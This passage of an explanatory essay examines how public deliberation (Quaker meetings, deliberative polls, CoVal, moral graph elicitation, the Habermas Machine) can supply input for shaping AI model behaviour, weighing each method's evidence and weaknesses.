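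Open online discussion combines participation with deliberation. After the 2025 Los Angeles fires, California invited affected residents onto a state platform called Engaged California. Two people who helped create it reported in the Los Angeles Times that more than 900 people posted over 1,300 comments and weighed 19 policy options against one another. Moderators had to act on fewer than 5 percent of the posts, and most of those were spam. But when people choose whether to join, those with more free time or a better-organised neighbourhood can have more say.

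A deliberative poll achieves equality and deliberation by giving a few hundred people an equal chance to speak and several days to think, but almost no one else takes part.

The trilemma describes a tendency, and better technology may weaken it. Tessler and colleagues discuss whether an AI mediator, which drafts statements for a group to approve, could let far more people deliberate. They also give an example of how slow older methods can be. In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating donated kidneys considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient would gain. Critics objected that it might treat elderly people unfairly and ignore medical urgency. Patients, doctors and advocates debated a replacement over many rounds of consultation, and the resulting algorithm weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, so deliberation can improve a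 life-and-death formula. But the process took 20 years, and AI developers replace their models much faster.

### The Quaker business method

The Quakers, a religious movement that began in England in the 1640s, have made collective decisions without voting for over 300 years. Their local and area groups in Britain hold about 7,000 business meetings a year, Cheng (2019) estimates in *A Cognitive Science Analysis of the Quaker Business Method*. Many activist groups that decide by consensus use procedures descended from Quaker ones. Quakers distinguish their method from secular consensus because they understand it as a search for God's will, but an outsider can follow the procedure without sharing that belief.

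A Quaker business meeting opens in silence. The clerk, who has prepared the agenda, introduces an item and gives the background without offering an opinion. Members then address the whole meeting, preferably once each, and leave a pause after every contribution. Britain Yearly Meeting's *General counsel on church affairs*, the rules of the British Quakers, discourages lobbying, rhetoric and hurried replies.

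When the clerk thinks the members are nearing agreement, he or she asks them to wait and drafts a minute. The minute records the "sense of the meeting", meaning what the members as a body are ready to do. The clerk judges this from everything people have said, without taking a vote. Members hear the draft and then accept, amend or decline it, and it has no force until they accept it. They do this in the same session because different people might attend a later meeting. If they remain divided, the clerk can postpone the matter.

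Members can express several degrees of dissent (Sheeran, 2003). The mildest is to say that one disagrees but does not wish to stand in the way, which accepts that the objection is not serious enough to stop the group. New England Yearly Meeting calls this "standing aside" and treats it as an expression of community with the meeting. A stronger step is to ask the clerk to record one's opposition in the minute, which Cheng found acceptable among American Quakers but apparently not among British ones. The strongest is to declare oneself "unable to unite" with the proposal. Whether the meeting then delays depends on how deep a principle is at stake, how much the group respects the objector, how urgent the matter is and how many others object.

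Accounts differ on whether one person can block a decision, but in practice an objection's weight depends on how other members judge it. *Non-Coercive Collective Decision-Making*, written by a Canadian Quaker for the anarchist think tank C4SS, says one person can, but adds that a clerk may override a small minority as a last resort. According to Montreal Quakers, if one person in a group of 30 cannot unite with a decision and everything else has failed, the clerk may ask whether anyone else sees spiritual weight in the objection. If nobody does, the meeting goes ahead. The British rules also tell members to be reluctant to prevent a minute that the general body feels to be right.

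A developer might like this method because it produces a text, such as an agreed minute on assisted dying, that could go into a rule document with little redrafting. The method can also produce answers that nobody brought to the meeting. According to C4SS, members often arrive expecting to choose between A and B and find a better option that they can all support.

However, the method depends on people who know each other. Members can judge whether an objector usually has a point, and they will meet again next month. A mini-public of strangers lacks this history, and its members may not share the patience that the C4SS piece describes as indispensable. Cheng argues that many parts of the method should help people to decide well. For example, silence slows hasty judgements, and a clerk who has to summarise everything keeps early contributions in mind. His argument makes the method plausible,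 but it draws on general findings about memory, bias and group pressure, and he does not compare how well Quakers and other people decide.

### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll surveys participants before and after they deliberate, and does not ask them to reach a consensus. Organisers recruit a stratified random sample and give everyone a questionnaire before they see any material. An advisory committee with differing views checks the briefing papers, which put the case for and against each proposal. Participants then meet, usually for a long weekend, and the organisers assign them at random to small groups. A moderator in each group makes sure the main arguments on both sides are heard and gives no opinion. The groups choose questions to ask panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the original questionnaire again, in confidence. Where they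 can, the organisers also give the questionnaire at both times to a control group that receives no briefing and does not deliberate.

America in One Room followed this plan in Dallas in September 2019. It brought together 526 registered voters, 523 of whom finished, and had a control group of 844. The discussion groups averaged about 13 people. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

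Fishkin and colleagues were most interested in the 26 proposals that divided the parties sharply. A proposal qualified if, before the weekend, at least 15 percent of Republicans were at one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of Democrats were at the other, with most of each party leaning toward its own end. After the weekend, the average Republican and the average Democrat were closer on 22 of the 26. The change was statistically significant on 19, including one proposal that both parties ended up favouring.

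The parties sometimes moved closer without meeting in the middle. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent while Democratic opposition rose from 58 to 75 percent, so the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved further. On a proposal to give every newborn a government savings bond, most of the change came from Democrats, whose support fell from 62 to 21 percent. On the Green New Deal, a large programme of climate investment, the gap grew slightly. Because each party moved towards the other on some subjects, the briefing papers are less likely to have simply favoured one side, though they could still have favoured one side on immigration and the other on spending.

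Participants who began at 0 or 10 also moved towards each other on all 26 proposals, and the difference between them and the control group was significant on each one. Without that comparison, the movement would prove little, because people at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, and careless answers the second time would produce the same pattern, but the control group had the same opportunity to drift inwards.

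It is less clear how long the changes last. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants moderated their views in the short run but later went back to their old ones. Fishkin and colleagues say that some effects faded but others lasted. For example, participants' voting intentions still differed from the control group's more than a year later. A developer who trains a model on answers given at the end of the deliberation may therefore be using preferences that people held for only a few months. A second survey a year later would show which answers had lasted.

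### When like-minded people deliberate

An experiment in Colorado had nearly the opposite result. Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants talked only with others from their own city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within each group became more alike, and the division between the two cities grew.

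Psychologists call this group polarisation, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two explanations for it. The first is that the arguments members hear mostly favour the group's existing view. If most members already support action on global warming, most of the reasons they offer will support it too, so each hears new reasons for her view and few against it. The second is social comparison, in which people adjust their opinions to stay in good standing with those around them.

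In Dallas, mixed groups, balanced papers and trained moderators widened the range of arguments, and confidential questionnaires with no show of hands reduced the pressure to conform. Fishkin and colleagues add that people think more carefully when they expect to justify themselves, and that many partisans had never seriously considered the other side's case.

Nobody can tell from these two experiments which feature mattered most, because several differed at once. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the information hardly changed their opinions, so the briefing papers alone probably didn't cause the difference. Privacy is probably not sufficient either. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, found that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike after like-minded people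 had talked. The most likely cause is therefore the mixing of people with opposing views, perhaps together with moderators who raised arguments that a group had missed. A good test would be to give like-minded groups balanced papers and moderators.

The polarisation in the Colorado discussions shows up only when we compare answers from before and after, across groups that started with different views. Judged only by agreement within each group, the discussions were a success. What happened in Boulder could easily happen with a developer's staff or a panel of its keenest users. They would discuss a rule, grow more confident in it and report a consensus, while the rest of the population moved no closer to accepting it.

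### Power inside the room

Even a well-mixed group can adopt the opinion of whoever talks most. Quaker clerks customarily try to prevent this by drawing out quiet members, and in London a clerk who has heard enough from one speaker stands up. Sheeran nevertheless reports that leaders can have too much influence at critical moments, and that some members use a capable leader as an excuse not to contribute.

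The clerk may also have too much influence, because they decide when the group is ready and write down what it thinks. Cheng points out that people defer to authority even more stubbornly than to majorities. To detect dominance, organisers can record who speaks and for how long, then check whether groups moved towards the answers their most talkative members gave on the first questionnaire. If groups did so whichever side those members were on, the arguments probably did not cause the shift.

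Getting rid of the leader does not solve the problem. Jo Freeman, an American feminist and political scientist, explained why in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay of the early 1970s about the women's liberation movement. In groups that refused to have officers or rules, some people still made the decisions, usually friends who talked between meetings. The group could not remove them because it had never appointed them, and newcomers could not find out how to gain influence. Freeman recommended giving particular people defined tasks, rotating those tasks and sharing information widely. In a mini-public, the warning sign would be a proposal that arrives already settled, which a handful of participants can explain and others have never heard discussed.

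Objectors also face pressure. Sunstein (2000) quotes the writer Patricia Wallace's description of how members of a polarising group become reluctant to mention facts that contradict the emerging consensus, so the group never considers them. When a Quaker objects, the clerk and people whom the objector respects may try hard to understand the objection, which Quakers call "labouring with" the person. The attention may be sincere, but it can also wear the objector down. Sheeran notes that some Quakers stay away from meetings at which they expect to be in the minority. The minutes of those meetings then record a unity that depended on their absence. Private questionnaires and attendance records can reveal these problems, although a private answer cannot distinguish someone who was persuaded from someone who gave in and later came to believe the group's view.

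Cheng describes Solomon Asch's experiments, in which a person heard six others give an obviously wrong answer and felt strong pressure to repeat it. When one other person gave a different answer, most people felt safe to disagree. This is a reason not to assign people to small groups entirely at random. In random groups of 13, a view that one person in ten holds will have exactly one supporter about 37 percent of the time. Organisers who know the first-questionnaire answers could seat people who share a minority view in pairs, but more groups would then have nobody who holds it.

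Giving objectors a veto protects them, but it also protects the status quo. The C4SS article says that Quakers in the eighteenth century took some fifty years to decide that slaveholding was impermissible, and then became leading opponents of slavery. It presents this as an example of patience. But for those decades the lack of unity allowed members to go on owning people, who suffered from the delay. Cheng similarly argues that a group that values unity too highly can use it as an excuse not to examine its entrenched views.

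In AI, the status quo is usually a rule the developer wrote. If changing it requires unanimity, a single participant can block any change, and a company that likes its current rule can easily consult the public without changing anything. A sign of this failure is that most participants support a series of proposals but none of them pass. A developer can guard against it by announcing in advance how much support a change needs and requiring its own rule to meet the same standard.

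### Deliberations about AI

Some deliberations on AI are about how models should behave, and others are about what governments should do. Meta's 2023 community forum on generative AI, a deliberative poll run with Stanford University, was about model behaviour. Participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered principles for chatbots, including how humanlike a chatbot should be.

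California's 2026 deliberation is about public policy. The state opened a survey to all residents in the spring and planned video discussions among a random, representative group for June. Jeffery Marino, who directs the state office that runs Engaged California, and Micah Weinberg, who helped design it, described the plan in the Los Angeles Times before the discussions, so their article has no results. They chose the subject partly because averages hide regional differences. Half of the residents of the Bay Area, the centre of the AI industry, say that AI has already reshaped their careers, while majorities elsewhere in the state say it has not affected their jobs. The choices they list include whether to protect existing jobs or speed up retraining, and whether to tax the AI industry or protect California's lead in it. The answers might help legislators write a budget, but a developer could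 not use them to grade a chatbot's reply.

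## Choosing what to ask people for

A panel can deliberate well and still give a developer nothing to train on. Organisers who want to influence a chatbot's replies can ask participants to rank outputs, write criteria for a good answer, agree on general principles, or explain the values behind a choice. On assisted dying, participants might supply the following:

| Kind of input | Example | How it can enter training |
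|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Answer B is better than answer A. | Developers fit a reward model to the choices. |
| Criterion | The answer should explain what the law allows. | A grader model checks each answer against a list of criteria and scores it by how many it meets. |
| Principle | The model should respect people's autonomy. | Developers put it in a rule document, which a grader model applies. |
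| Value | When advising someone who is dying, notice what she still hopes to do. | A grader model finds the value that fits the conversation and scores how well the answer follows it. |

### Rankings

Ranking answers is easier than describing a good one, but a ranking does not show why someone preferred one answer to another. She may like its kindness, its legal detail or just its length, and a reward model can learn to favor any of these from her choice.

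After collecting people's choices, developers can try to work out the reasons for them. OpenAI has described a method called ARGO, in which one model writes lists of criteria and another uses each list to judge pairs of answers. Training then rewards the first model for lists that lead to the same verdicts as an existing reward model. The lists make the reward model easier to inspect, but a list can reproduce people's choices without containing their reasons.

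Rankings also depend on which answers people see. If every answer refuses to discuss assisted dying, people who wanted an explanation cannot show it by ranking them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset, illustrates with experiments that standard ways of collecting preferences cannot capture some of them.

### Criteria for a good answer

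OpenAI compared public rankings of answers with its Model Spec in *Collective alignment* (2025). In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked people directly for their reasons. They recruited about 1,000 participants from 19 countries for OpenAI and showed each of them up to 20 invented prompts on contested subjects. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt, then rated six criteria from -10 to 10. A negative number meant the model should avoid what the criterion described, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, but other participants never saw these, so each has only the rating of the person who wrote it.

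Language models then removed unusable entries, such as "+1" and a request to be neutral while taking a side. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues released these as a full set, along with a smaller core set. To make the core set, they used language models and human review to reword every criterion as something a good answer should satisfy, merge duplicates, and keep up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt.

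An answer's core score is the share of the core criteria it meets. For the full score, each criterion the answer meets contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and the total is divided by the highest achievable score. Since the fourth root of 16 is 2, a criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average counts as much as one that its author alone rates at 10. This weighting keeps unusual concerns from disappearing but also favours people who exaggerate.

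To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people (685 from the first study and 297 new) rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Each participant compared the crowd's original favourite with two rewritten versions, one changed to meet more of the criteria and the other only to be clearer and more helpful. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

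No single score can match everyone when people disagree. If 70 percent of people prefer A to B, even a perfect score matches only 70 percent of them, and two people picked at random agree just 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A fair comparison is therefore between how often the score matched raters and how often raters agreed with one another. Hitzig and colleagues plot the raters' agreement as a dotted line but don't give the number in their text.

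Their other main result allows a rough estimate. They combined everyone's rankings into one order per prompt, and the full score ordered 75 percent of pairs the same way (76 percent for the core score). Suppose the majority on each pair was 70 percent. A score that matched the majority 75 percent of the time would then match individual participants 60 percent of the time, which is close to the actual rate. On that assumption, the score predicted a participant's choice about as well as another participant's choice would have. The estimate could be off by several points, because some pairs were surely more divisive than others. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), by comparison, raters choosing between AI agents' responses in privacy-sensitive tasks agreed 78.1 percent of the time, perhaps because that task left less room for conflicting values.

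The 75 percent figure probably overstates how well the criteria capture disagreements about values. On the original answers, the full and core scores matched the crowd's order on only 61 and 58 percent of pairs, even though the same participants had supplied the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly because the answers differed. OpenAI had generated the original answers to represent opposing viewpoints, whereas all three answers in the later test were versions of one that people already liked. The criteria may therefore be better at predicting which version of an acceptable answer people prefer than which viewpoint they want.

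### What the core set leaves out

One CoVal prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full set includes a criterion that the answer should stick to economics and avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. Other criteria in the set are that it should assess the effects on gender equality, point out patriarchal power, and explain the Islamic context. All had positive average ratings, but no answer could satisfy them all.

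The core set resolves the conflict by requiring a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality, and simple analogies. It also drops the request for Islamic context. An answer that gives the user only what she asked for can meet at most three of the four criteria. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core set often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants, more than a third of whom lived in the United States. A panel in Senegal might well have kept different criteria.

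The process doesn't remove every conflict either. In another prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under the core set, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions, but it should also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which many religious parents would call an opinion. Because the criteria are public, critics can at least find the problem. Hitzig and colleagues suggest removing a disputed criterion to see whether that changes which model scores higher.

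CoVal is meant mainly as a diagnostic tool, and its creators warn that a system trained to maximise the scores could learn to write long, checklist-style answers. Training on criteria is still practical. *RubricHub* (2026) used about 110,000 AI-generated lists of criteria to train Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, partly by reinforcement learning and partly by generating several answers and training on the good ones. The model then beat GPT-5 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. But HealthBench also grades answers against lists of criteria, so this is little evidence that people would prefer the model's answers.

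### General principles

A principle covers cases that nobody thought to ask about, but people can agree on its wording and disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone would accept that a chatbot should respect human dignity, but one person may think this means answering a dying patient's questions about assisted dying, while another may think it means never discussing ending a life.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gives examples from an exercise in which members of the public voted on short statements for an AI's constitution. The statements they agreed on included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". Klingefjord and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to pick weak examples, but it is hard to see how a grader could use either statement to choose between two serious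 answers. They also point out that a list of principles often doesn't establish which one takes priority in a particular conversation.

Organisers can expose this kind of empty agreement by asking the people who endorsed a principle to apply it to particular answers. If they split evenly, the principle has not settled the question, no matter how many of them voted for it.

### The values behind a choice

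Klingefjord and colleagues propose collecting values through a process they call moral graph elicitation. They define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice, if it matters to her for its own sake. Suppose she is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend. She needs it to be open, but that is only a practical requirement. If she also looks for somewhere they can talk intimately, that reflects a value.

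In their trial, a GPT-4 chatbot interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to one of three prompts. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and the third asked which weapons the January 6 rioters had used. If participants offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot could ask what good the underlying rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for doing so and what that person would pay attention to.

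The chatbot turned a participant's answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. One of the paper's illustrations replaces the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" with helping a girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. A grader can check an answer for that kind of help more easily than for "tradition". Ninety-seven percent of participants produced a card.

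The next step was to compare the cards. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another in a specific context, such as advising someone in distress. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a value as wiser if it clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that context. If a majority judged that the person had become wiser, the researchers added a link from the old value to the new one, and these links form the network called the moral graph.

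The values were ranked with PageRank, an algorithm originally used to rank web pages, which passes support along the links between them. If participants judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then both judgements raise D's score. A developer could look up the highest-ranked value for the context of a conversation and have people or a model rate answers by how well they follow it.

The trial involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, who took a median of 15 minutes. It produced 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle (a set of values in which each was judged wiser than the one before, and the first wiser than the last). Afterwards, 89.1 percent felt well represented. Participants also saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 percent thought their value's position was fair. That may partly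 be because everyone saw a value ranked below their own.

Klingefjord and colleagues hoped the method would bring out relevant experience without anyone choosing experts. They identified 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank results as more people took part but fell slightly in the count of direct votes. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since the value appeared in only about 13 of those conversations (22 percent).

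Participants approved of values that came from other prompts about as often as values from their own prompt (38.3 versus 38.2 percent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise to new situations. But if a value that someone described while thinking about abortion fits a homework dispute equally well, it may be nearly as vague as the principles the researchers criticise.

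The stories are a more serious weakness. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. Organisers could test this by having the model write a second story in which someone makes the opposite change. If participants approve of that change too, they are responding to the storytelling.

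The interview may also leave out the disagreement it was supposed to resolve. Someone who believes that abortion is murder might agree that a frightened girl needs wise people around her, and still object strongly if the chatbot tells her where to find a clinic. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people whose first messages sounded more ideological were just as likely as others to agree that their values expressed what they cared about. But nobody in the trial judged the answers of a model trained on those values.

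Evidence since then is limited. Klingefjord raised $5,550 for *Wise AI*, a project to fine-tune an open model as a next step, and the funding page lists it as complete. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from AI systems to institutions. No independent group appears to have repeated the original trial, so it remains unclear whether people outside the United States would converge in the same way or whether anyone would prefer the resulting chatbot.

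### How answers differ between populations

Whatever kind of input a developer collects, the result depends on who supplies it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many preference judgements come from a very small pool of raters, some of them inside the developer's organisation. Opening a project to volunteers does not necessarily produce a representative group. The review describes one such project with over 13,000 contributors writing in 35 languages, but 89.1 percent of them identified as male and their median age was 26.

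Two datasets are attempts to do better. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants and focused on value-laden subjects and controversies between cultures, where it calls disagreement between individuals "rife". According to *PRISM-X* (2026), these participants came from 75 countries, and each wrote two to five sentences on how an AI should behave. They then talked with several models and rated the replies, so researchers can compare the principles a person states with the answers that person likes.

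PRISM includes samples of 300 people from Britain and 300 from the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The other countries average at most about 12 participants each, enough to show that individuals disagree but too few to describe what Kenyans or Chileans want. Community Alignment instead recruited 15,000 people from only five countries, according to the same review.

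Even a large national sample can mislead if researchers reduce it to group averages. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) notes that sorting raters by demographics ignores disagreement within each group. Some researchers instead train models to predict each rater's judgements separately, but *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that these models worked better for people with popular opinions. Having more answers from a person did not significantly improve the predictions for that person. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a developer could recruit people with unusual views, record what they want, and still lose much of that information in training.

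### When answers mislead

People's answers depend on how organisers put the question. CoVal's participants ranked each set of answers twice, first by their own preferences and then by what would be best for the world. When the prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef, one participant's first choice by personal preference was an answer defending beef as part of many cultures' heritage, but the same person ranked it last for the world. Both rankings may be sincere, so a developer has to decide which question it wants answered before training on either ranking.

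Numbers and examples can also influence people's answers. PRISM's designers hid the 1–100 scores behind a sliding scale to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or idea one has just seen. Hitzig and colleagues suspect that their ready-made criteria may also have anchored participants. Organisers can measure such effects by randomly assigning participants to different wordings, and should put little trust in a majority that appears under only one wording.

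Mistaken beliefs are harder to spot because a rating mixes what a person values with what she thinks is true. One CoVal prompt is about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Participants wanted the answer to take seriously the possibility that people would work less. How much weight that possibility deserves depends partly on the results of past trials, which some participants may have had wrong. Participants also asked for evidence from real trials. That criterion is safer because a model that follows it can correct a participant's mistake, whereas a criterion like "Tell the user that basic income makes people stop working" would build the mistake into the objective.

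Someone may want the model to refuse questions about assisted dying because she believes that frank answers lead to more suicides. Organisers can ask what she would want if the evidence showed no such effect and if it showed a large one, so that her answers remain useful in either case. She may also be mistaken about the technology. For example, a criterion such as "Check that the user is an adult" is of little use if the model has no reliable way to check.

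Finally, people who judge one thing at a time can avoid trade-offs. CoVal's scale allowed participants to give every criterion a 10, and they wanted an answer about basic income to include statistics, thorough arguments on both sides, historical examples and an account of where the idea came from. Hitzig and colleagues note that an answer that earned a full score would be too long. Giving participants a fixed number of points to divide among the criteria would force them to show which criteria they would give up.

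The same problem arises between cases. Participants may want a full answer for a dying woman of 70 and a refusal for a depressed boy of 16 who claims to be her. If both type the same words, the model cannot treat them differently. Organisers would learn more by describing all the kinds of people who might send that message, with a rough estimate of how common each kind is, and asking participants for one response to all of them.

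## Using language models to draft group statements and stand in for participants

A panel that deliberates about assisted dying may produce fifty written opinions but no single text that a grader could apply. Someone has to draft that text, as the clerk does in a Quaker meeting. Since 2022, researchers have tested language models as drafters, and some have since proposed that models also stand in for the participants.

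### Drafting statements for approval

This line of work began at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to draft group statements. People in the UK, in groups of four or five, each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to renationalise the railways. Chinchilla used the group's opinions to write 16 candidate statements. A reward model then used each member's opinion to predict how far that member would agree with each candidate. The system combined these predictions into one score per candidate and showed the group the highest-scoring one.

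This prediction depends on the person's own opinion, so a statement can score well for one member and badly for another. Ordinary RLHF gives each statement a single score, but here the disagreement remains when the system makes its choice.

Participants rated drafts from 1 to 7 for quality and, separately, for agreement. Bakker and colleagues trained the drafting model on those that averaged at least 6 for quality, ignoring agreement so that the drafts would keep a range of positions. They used the agreement ratings to train the reward model.

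Participants preferred the finished system's statements to those of prompted models, which had instructions but no extra training, more than 70 percent of the time. In a second test, each person's favourite of three model statements beat their favourite of the other members' written opinions 65 percent of the time, or 59.5 percent on topics unlike those in training. This was a fairly easy test, because the people who wrote the opinions had no reason to look for wording that others could accept. A more direct test used questions that had split the group, and on 40.8 percent of them the system produced at least one statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

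Bakker and colleagues tested whether statements won approval simply by being pleasant and vague. They had the system draft some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling anyone. Members whose opinions were left out agreed with the statements less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, although they rated their quality about the same. The model was therefore using the particular opinions it received. But the drop in agreement was modest, so much of the approval must have come from overlap between members' opinions or from the statements' general appeal.

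A fluent draft can leave out something important, as happened in one statement picked at random from those on divisive questions. The question was whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One person said yes, citing pollution, fuel and deaths. Another wanted to keep the higher limits but reduce some lower ones, such as 30 miles per hour in built-up areas, and enforce them better. The third thought the limits were mainly fine. The model generated a statement calling current speed limits appropriate and recommending stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel and pollution. It didn't propose lowering any limit, although two of the three people wanted at least some limits lowered.

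### Whose approval counts

Choosing the best candidate requires a rule for combining the members' predicted approval. Suppose three people consider two statements about assisted dying. Statement A says that the model should answer an adult's questions fully. Statement B says that it should explain the law and suggest talking to a doctor. The reward model predicts these approvals out of 10:

| Statement | Predicted approvals | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
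|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 2 | 6.67 | 5.45 | 2 |
| B | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A rule that maximises the average picks A. A rule that looks only at the least satisfied member, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, picks B. Bakker and colleagues treat these as the two ends of one family of rules:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the members' predicted approvals, and α sets how strongly the rule penalises inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the average. Low approvals weigh more as α rises, and in the limit only the lowest one counts. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the rule uses the geometric mean instead. In the example, the choice switches from A to B when α reaches about 0.59.

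In practice, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the rules in either average agreement or that of the most dissatisfied member. They suggest that the averaging rule already selected statements that also suited minorities. Another possible reason is that 16 drafts written by one model from the same few opinions may rarely differ as starkly as A and B. If so, the rule could matter a great deal with more varied drafts.

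Averaging also assumes that one person's 9 means the same as another's, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate. Tessler and colleagues make this point in their 2026 paper on AI mediation, and the system that succeeded Bakker's uses rankings instead. But rankings don't record how strongly someone objects. In the example, two of the three members prefer A, so A wins, and it would still win if the third member's approval fell from 2 to 0.

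### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called this successor the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public reasoning. It works like a mediator who sees each party privately and then proposes wording to all of them. A round on one question takes a group of about five people roughly 15 minutes:

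1. Each member spends five minutes privately writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla drafts 16 candidate statements from the opinions.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to give the members several drafts.
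5. The members rate and rank those drafts themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their real rankings.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to produce revised statements, which it selects in the same way.
7. The members rank the revisions, and then each says whether she prefers the winning revision or the first winner.

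The Schulze method compares the statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every other one wins. Sometimes the comparisons form a loop. Suppose that among nine people A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The method then compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its narrowest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A wins.

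The Schulze method also prevents near-copies of a statement from hurting the original's chances, which matters when one model writes all the candidates. If members could vote only for their first choice, ten versions of a popular statement might split its supporters and let an unpopular one win.

Each round therefore has a simulated election followed by a real one. Goodhart's law applies to the simulated election because the predicted rankings are only a proxy. The real election is an important safeguard because members rank the drafts themselves and can reject one that the reward model overrated.

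Tessler and colleagues tested versions of the system with parts removed, and they credit the simulated election (the predicted rankings together with the voting rule) with most of the system's success in winning endorsement. In the 2022 results, however, training the drafting model on well-rated statements raised agreement about three times as much as choosing among the drafts did (0.40 against 0.12 in the regression estimates). Both findings may be right, since the two systems differ in several ways, but it would be rash to assume that a simulated election will make up for poor drafts.

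### Comparison with human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred. The other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time.

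The machine's statements averaged 126 words against the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly when the analysis controlled for length. A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no significant difference between the machine's statements and the mediators' in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's advantage therefore seems to lie partly in good writing. The mediators were also amateurs, and neither they nor the machine could revise a statement after criticism, which is where an experienced mediator might do best.

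Across three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 245 participants. All of them wrote critiques, but the system received these for only some of the later drafts. The groups ranked those drafts higher, which means the critiques improved the text.

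### Whether people came to agree

The system was trained to write statements that group members would endorse, which they could do without changing their opinions on the underlying question. To see whether their opinions changed, Tessler and colleagues took the shares of each group on the two sides of the question and subtracted the smaller from the larger, so a group of five that splits 4 to 1 scores 60 percentage points. The score rose by about eight points on average after the discussions. In one set of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

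Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups came no closer together. This suggests that joint statements help groups converge beyond the effect of reading other opinions. However, these participants didn't write critiques either, so the extra reflection from writing them could explain part of the difference. An exploratory analysis makes that less likely, because groups also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, and those rounds had no critiques. A good joint statement may therefore help regardless of who writes it.

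Participants reported no change in their own views in 60.3 percent of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group in 30.1 percent.

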